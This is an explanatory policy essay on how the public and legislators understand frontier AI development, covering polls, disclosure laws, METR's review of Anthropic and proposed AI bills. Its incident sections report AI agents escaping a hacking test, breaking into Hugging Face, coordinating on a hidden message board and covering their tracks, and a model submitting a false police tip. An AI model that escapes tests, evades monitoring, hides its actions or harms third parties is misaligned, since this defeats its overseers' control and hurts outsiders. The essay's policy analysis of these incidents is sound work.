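If the public misjudges AI because it does not see how developers work, a developer's employees should describe today's systems differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check by comparing US adults with Anthropic staff. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal version that month, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

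Anthropic employees and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed sharply about what it will be able to do. *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an article on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, reports that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public, and 91% of employees expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of employees.

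The agreement on the present does not show that the public is well informed. Anthropic's employees were divided on whether a current system could carry out a professional study, so there is no accepted answer against which to judge the public's. Even when equal shares of two groups say yes, their reasons can differ. One person might say yes because a chatbot writes fluently, and an engineer because she has watched an agent run experiments.

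TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, it should also have affected judgements of the present. That is a fair point, but employees also see how fast things change. TecnoAndroid also reports that the code output of Anthropic's engineers tripled in a month after coding agents arrived, and someone who has lived through one such jump may expect another. The public could not watch this happen because it took place among staff inside the company.

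Experience with AI explains part of the difference. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it could do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery, compared with 28% of people who had never used such tools and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Regular users in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 40% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's employees expected 75%.

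Much of the remaining gap could be due to who chooses to work at Anthropic, and the company has a commercial interest in high expectations. The staff may also be right. Public expectations are changing quickly too. In September, Morning Consult repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery with 7,613 adults, and 44% said yes, up from 39% a month earlier. With samples this large, chance would normally explain only a point or two of that rise.

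The survey covers what AI can do and will do, but does not measure whether people know how Anthropic decides that a model is ready for release.

### Beliefs about testing before release

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans whether the government already tests or approves AI models before release, or what they know about the companies' own tests. This is a serious gap because many polls ask whether the public wants such testing.

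In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 59% supported government testing of AI models. Respondents had first read that the federal government "has been working with major AI companies" so that its experts could test the most advanced models before release. The result therefore doesn't show how many of them already knew about the tests.

The poll also asked voters to choose between voluntary and required government review. A voter who assumes that AI companies already need approval, as drug makers do, would choose required review, and so would a voter who knows that they do not and wants Congress to change this. Only the second voter is asking for a new law. If many voters were like the first, a legislator who voted against the requirement might hear few complaints until something went wrong.

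Other polls ask about trust. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, asks whom they would trust more to determine whether a model is safe. Respondents can answer without knowing who does this now. In November 2025, 70% of the 2,257 likely voters in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority. Some of them may have thought the companies did no testing, and others may have read a system card and thought it lacked detail.

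Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained about the president's approach in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), saying that "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". Her remark suggests that she did not think the government approved models before release, but it doesn't show whether she had heard of the voluntary tests, and she is only one person.

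Any of these polls could easily include a direct question on whether a company must get the federal government's approval before it releases its most advanced model. To be useful, it would have to come before any question that describes the current arrangements. Two more questions could cover who normally runs the safety tests on a new model and whether employees use it before the public does.

### From the public to legislators

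Legislators learn about public opinion partly through polls, and some pollsters aim to inform them. In Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* (January 2025), Daniel Colson, the director of the AI Policy Institute, said it was "very important" for elected leaders to know that their constituents "very much want" safety rules. A University of Maryland survey that August asked about five proposals then before Congress. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents favoured all five, though they found the argument that regulation might harm innovation somewhat convincing.

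Polls like these measure the public's preferences well but show little of what the public knows, because pollsters rarely ask about it. Searchlight did ask, but its published analysis concentrated on attitudes. A legislator who reads that most voters want safety tests learns something about her chances of re-election, but not whether those voters think a passed test proves a model safe, or whether she should think so herself.

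It is also uncertain how much of this polling legislators see, since Colson's remark is only about what they ought to know. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Eileen Yam, who directs research at Pew, says that much of the debate about AI takes place in "elite circles" of insiders, industry leaders and policymakers. Surveys can bring other people's views into that discussion only if someone in it reads them.

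Legislators may also learn about AI development from constituents' letters and calls, but this is only an assumption. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many letters about AI mention training, testing or release, or of how often a letter has taught a legislator something about them. People who write to their representatives are not a random sample of the public, and most probably write about effects they have noticed, such as a lost job or a data centre near their home. Aides may then reduce hundreds of letters to a tally for and against.

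Legislators read the same news and use the same chatbots as the rest of the public, so some of them presumably share the mistaken belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database. A constituent who works for a frontier developer could correct this and many other misconceptions, but she may be bound by a confidentiality agreement with her employer. A bill to override such agreements was still before Congress in June 2026.

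## What information leaves the companies

Most of what legislators can learn about development practices comes from documents the developers write. California and the European Union now require some of these documents, and New York will from January 2027. Outside assessors, state investigators and departing employees have provided some of the missing information, often after something had gone wrong.

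### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A developer normally publishes a system card on the day it releases the model, when its staff may already have been using the model for months. The company chooses the tests and the wording. A legislator can compare the results with the thresholds in the company's previously published safety framework. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but usually no independent party confirms the whole card.

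A model that never goes on sale may get no system card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The public learned of them from an outside assessment in November.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which come closer to describing how the company works. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February 2026 report that deals with AI speeding up AI research, and thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's evidence included a survey of how staff used the company's model. In METR's view, the survey showed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. A careful reader could have spotted this weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"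 section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal research tests, which readers could not have checked.

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies' openness using 100 indicators on matters such as training data, computing power and risk. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 41. IBM came first with 95, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but the indicators and the list of companies have since changed, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

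IBM's score suggests that a large company can publish nearly everything on the list, although IBM does not train frontier models and so has fewer secrets that rivals would want. The index also gives points for disclosure regardless of content, so a company that truthfully reports a weak test can earn the same point as one that reports a thorough test.

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act is much broader and includes a chapter on general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes in detail how developers can comply with that chapter.

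| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue above $500 million | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the strictest duties |
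| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| For officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Full safety framework, model report and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
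| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses one trillion parameters for every token therefore reaches the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 17 trillion tokens (10<sup>26</sup> / (6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>), and the EU's threshold after a tenth as many. California also counts the computing power used in post-training.

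SB 53 covers internal deployment, which system cards mostly leave out. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The public cannot obtain these summaries through the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature but need not, and its first annual summary of those reports, with the companies' names removed, is due in January 2027. A Californian legislator could therefore wait a year or more for official news of an incident the office already knew about.

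The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but does not require an independent audit. Before publishing, developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, and it excludes many failures that a legislator might want to hear about. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only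 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In Europe, companies send their fullest documents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The office can demand more information and evaluate a model itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to show in some other way that it does. Signatories promise to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

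### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue over material errors or omissions, so the company's lawyers have a reason to be careful. Auditors check the financial statements and the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the document, but neither repeats a model evaluation to check the company's description of it.

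Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in November 2026. In an amended filing on 10 November, it told investors that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A legislator following AI safety might not think to look for this in a filing about a share sale.

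Securities filings must contain what matters to investors, who may care more about a lost customer than about a test that went badly. Only companies that sell securities to the public file them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has filed reports for two decades, but they cover a whole group of businesses, in which a single model is a small item.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The filing came five days after a much more detailed outside account of the same subject by METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the results, notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got to. METR worked from the company's records and what its employees said.

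Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate.

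The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty in the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also relied on evidence other than benchmarks, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

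Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

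Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

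Both of his reasons are plausible, and either could explain the removals, so an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead. METR reported the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. That figure is consistent with the public wording, but a legislator who read only the public version would probably have imagined a smaller number.

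METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

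METR depends on the companies for access, which they can refuse next time. KSL reports that METR lives on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it free use of their models. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in one year, which is some evidence that this dependence has not made it timid. It also published the assessment fairly quickly, a week after its access ended, though more than two months after the August report it corrected.

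### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had escaped while taking a test of hacking skills. According to Hugging Face, they were looking for the test's answers, and they gained access to five customer datasets.

OpenAI invited three researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 38-page report followed in late August. Outsiders learned from them that OpenAI had been running more than 1,000 agents, had accidentally given them impossible tasks, and had failed to notice for two months that they were hacking through multiple systems. The agents had shared tricks on a hidden message board, covered up evidence of what they had done, and got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Someone who had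 read all of OpenAI's system cards might not have learned of the lapse in monitoring, because a system card would not normally describe how closely the company watches an experiment while it is running.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the tight restrictions on the investigators. They could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices, over six days in all, and could see only logs from the week of the attack. OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read them, and METR's chief scientist found that this AI accepted the agents' reasoning too readily. The investigators did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until their last day. OpenAI's report covered the break-in to the company's own systems in less depth, but Buck Shlegeris, who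 runs Redwood, thinks that break-in was probably more important.

The announcement led Anthropic to review its own test transcripts, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a wider search brought the total to four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In the partner's system, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the system was misconfigured and the connection was real.

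On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a separate case in which models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. A source told Axios for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in other cases developers and outside evaluators had not fully agreed on procedures before they started. These disclosures showed that an outside test can itself be a hazard and that responsibility for it may be unclear. This might surprise a legislator who had assumed that outside tests were the safest part of the process.

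In May 2026 METR published a report based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. METR now wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

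State investigators may have obtained more information than the public did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This is the state's account, and the two totals may depend on what each side counts as an incident. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports.

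SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would count only if the agents' deception of OpenAI showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is open to dispute. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors a federal bill on the subject, called the incident unprecedented but said he could not be sure, because reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". He was right about reporting to Congress, since no general federal law required developers to tell it about such incidents.

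### The false police tip

The next case was smaller and showed a different kind of delay. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone near the scene. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic had asked Claude to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone. Few outsiders are likely to have known that a developer was testing models on live public websites without the owners' knowledge.

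Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Almost all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Deadlines such as New York's 72 hours start only once a developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so they would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. The tip would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California.

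The same report described models submitting a real government form and using a flaw in a university's server to run commands. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies concerned, but did not name most of the organisations, many of which had asked for confidentiality to protect their systems. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, as saying that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional". His statement, made on social media, does not create a rule, though he may have wanted to establish one.

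### Employees who speak out

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A day later his post had more than 115 million views. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

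Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right, since other people with similar access have stayed. But he was not alone in his concern. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government that summer to pace AI development. A legislator drafting a rule cannot learn from such a general warning whether a company skipped a test or left out a result. An employee who revealed those details would take a greater legal risk.

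SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. But the ban covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues within the company. It does not cover posts on social media or calls to a state senator.

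Other laws protect employees who suspect a violation of the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects people who testify about a suspected violation before a public body holding a hearing. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

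Existing whistleblower protections leave a gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal. A frontier developer's own policies govern much of its training and testing, so an engineer who sees colleagues ignore a warning may have no legal violation to report. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect reports of substantial dangers as well as violations, and would stop employers from making staff waive those rights.

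### Trade secrets, security and the need to know

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a less careful rival catch up, and a description of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. Legislators can decide whether companies should report incidents without seeing either. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Inspectors in those industries can see confidential material without publishing it.

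Under that solution, a legislature would still have to trust the inspector's verdict, much as readers now have to trust METR's. A legal right of access for the inspector would help, because the company could not then set the terms or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Some legislators could also read the evidence in confidence, as members of intelligence committees do, though they would need staff who could understand it.

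The case for secrecy is much weaker for simple facts about the process. A competitor would learn little about how to build a model from the date most employees first got access to one, the number of test escapes in a quarter, or the name of whoever checked a result. California's dispute with OpenAI over 27 or 80 incidents concerns a number of this sort.

Published incident counts could mislead legislators if they used them to rank companies. Anthropic found its four cases only because it searched 481 million transcripts, and a company that searched none could truthfully report that it knew of no incidents. A rule that punished high counts without requiring a search would give developers a reason to stop searching.

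## How understanding shapes judgements about safeguards and oversight

A legislator who thinks a model becomes dangerous when customers get it will write a rule about release, but one who knows that the developer's staff may have used it for months before then will probably want the rule to start earlier. Recent AI bills differ on when rules should start, how to identify a dangerous model, what tests can prove, and whether anyone can recall a model. Positions on all four depend on beliefs about development practices.

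Five proposals, none of them law, show the range. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as much heavier regulation than the law California passed a year later. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without him. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her revision with Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The fifth is a bill that Anthropic was showing privately to members of Congress until it leaked in October. Baker Botts, a law firm, summarizes its terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

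| | Models covered | When duties begin | Role of tests | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, costing at least $100 million | Before training | Developer's own assessment and an outside audit | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; further duties depend on revenue and spending | Partly during development; public report due by release | Licensed outside assessors review the largest developers | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use |
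| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Government approval, relying on outside assessors | Government can block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Before staff use | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards | Commerce Secretary can block release or order an emergency halt |
| Anthropic's bill | Very large models from developers with high AI revenue or research spending | Regular reviews of the developer and its models | Registered outside assessors | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

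### What marks a dangerous model

Compute thresholds rest on the belief that models trained with more computation are more capable and therefore more dangerous. This has been roughly true. A developer can also tell before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold.

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token allows about two for making a prediction and four for working out how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes

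6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

That is nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for its strictest duties, but less than half of California's 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU would require the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents, while California's frontier law would not apply to it. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> in pre-training.

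Many models fall between the two thresholds. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that around fifteen models were between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, and only three were above: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its hacking capabilities had alarmed the White House a month earlier. Mythos was probably left out because developers seldom publish their training compute totals. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a law applies to a particular model.

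The formula leaves out post-training. California and the FRONTIER Act both add it to the total, so the developer in the example would cross their threshold if it spent another 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning, slightly more than it used for pre-training. The formula also does not account for the computation a model uses to answer, the quality of its data or the tools it can operate. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given ability, the total falls by half without making the model any less dangerous.

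Distillation creates another gap because a small model that learns from a large model's outputs benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own training total. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. CSIS attributes this clause to concern about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that legislators dropped it because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

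The thresholds are partly political. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the EU's figure was a compromise between factions that wanted 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Newsom warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be equally dangerous.

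A legislature that takes this warning seriously will let a regulator extend the rules to smaller models. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to take account of advances in algorithms, but allows the official only to raise the threshold. This limit makes sense if dangerous models will always be larger than today's, but not if efficiency keeps improving and smaller models become dangerous. The sponsors may have understood this and accepted the limit so that a future regulator could not extend the law to small firms.

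Even specialists can get the units wrong. CSIS explains FLOPs as floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, but the thresholds concern a total number of operations. If a statute made the same mistake with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, it would cover nobody. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, performs about 10<sup>20</sup> per second, so reaching 10<sup>26</sup> per second would take a million such data centres.

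A definition based on ability avoids these problems, but a developer may not know whether a system meets it until the system has been built and tested. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a planned bill by Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar that would ban the development of "superintelligence", including systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. A developer could break this ban before tests showed that it had built such a system. To enforce the ban earlier, a regulator would have to rely on computation or some other forecast of ability.

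### When risk begins

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff does not count. The developer must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks before or when it deploys the model. Anthropic would not have had to publish such a report for its three unreleased models while they stayed inside the company.

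Other clauses do cover internal use by a developer's staff. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework covering its decisions on internal use and report catastrophic risks from that use to the government. The sponsors evidently knew that developers use models internally and chose to regulate this more lightly than release.

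The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models involved was an internal prototype. The MONITOR Act's approval before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The SAFE AI Act's tests before staff use would probably also have come too late, because the models were still being tested when they got out. A legislator who wanted to prevent a similar incident would need rules on containment and monitoring during development.

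Some powers in the SAFE draft apply during development. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how much the company puts into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Maloy, one of the sponsors, says that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her phrase suggests a rule about release, although her draft starts earlier. This is poor evidence of what she understands, because it is only a line in a press release.

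Reporting rules also depend on when legislators think an incident can happen. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so it would very likely have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

### What tests can prove

Approval before release gives a lot of weight to a passed test. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, the rule of three, a standard statistical approximation, puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At a million requests a day, the model could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Even this limit assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if it can distinguish tests from real use.

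Researchers have not yet agreed on good tests for the most severe risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, argues that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, agrees that nobody can say when a developer has tested a model enough to call it safe. People who know that tests are immature can still disagree about who should run them. The opinion piece concludes that the government should license private assessors, because a market for their services would attract money and talent to the missing science. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors instead want government evaluators to do the testing, which would require a government able to hire them.

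Some clauses in the July FRONTIER text suit immature tests. An outside assessor applying for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the government must revoke the licence if those methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the assessor verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had pointed out the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire such an assessor. The assessor could then ask for records at any time.

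But the standard the assessor must apply is very demanding. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A test might show that a model can help to design a toxin, but not how many people will try to use it that way, or how to weigh their victims against the patients the same model might help to cure. Two competent assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the safeguards are acceptable.

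A legislator can support approval requirements without believing that passing a test proves a model is safe. The requirements give outsiders time to examine the model and put the burden of proof on the developer, and a failed test is still a good reason to delay a release. Legislators who support approval for these reasons will want a way to withdraw it later, which those who treat a pass as proof of safety may not think to ask for.

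### Whether a model can be recalled

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. Developers can realistically do this for models on their own servers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

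A duty to shut down a model does nothing about open weights that other people have already downloaded. Developers worried that the original version of SB 1047 might make them responsible for copies they could not reach. The final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, which made it possible to fulfil but let a developer escape most of it by publishing the weights. CSIS calls the shutdown clause one of the bill's most controversial provisions and finds nothing like it in the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

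Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model, or its release or internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The orders and penalties would apply to the developer, but not to the thousands of other people who might have the model's weights on their own computers.

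Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the chance to act is before publication. Under the FRONTIER text, releasing the weights can count as a substantial modification, which would oblige the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. That requirement is sensible for a step that can't be undone, but the developer still wouldn't need permission. An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's would let the government refuse, but withdrawing approval after publication would have little effect, even if later tests revealed a dangerous ability.

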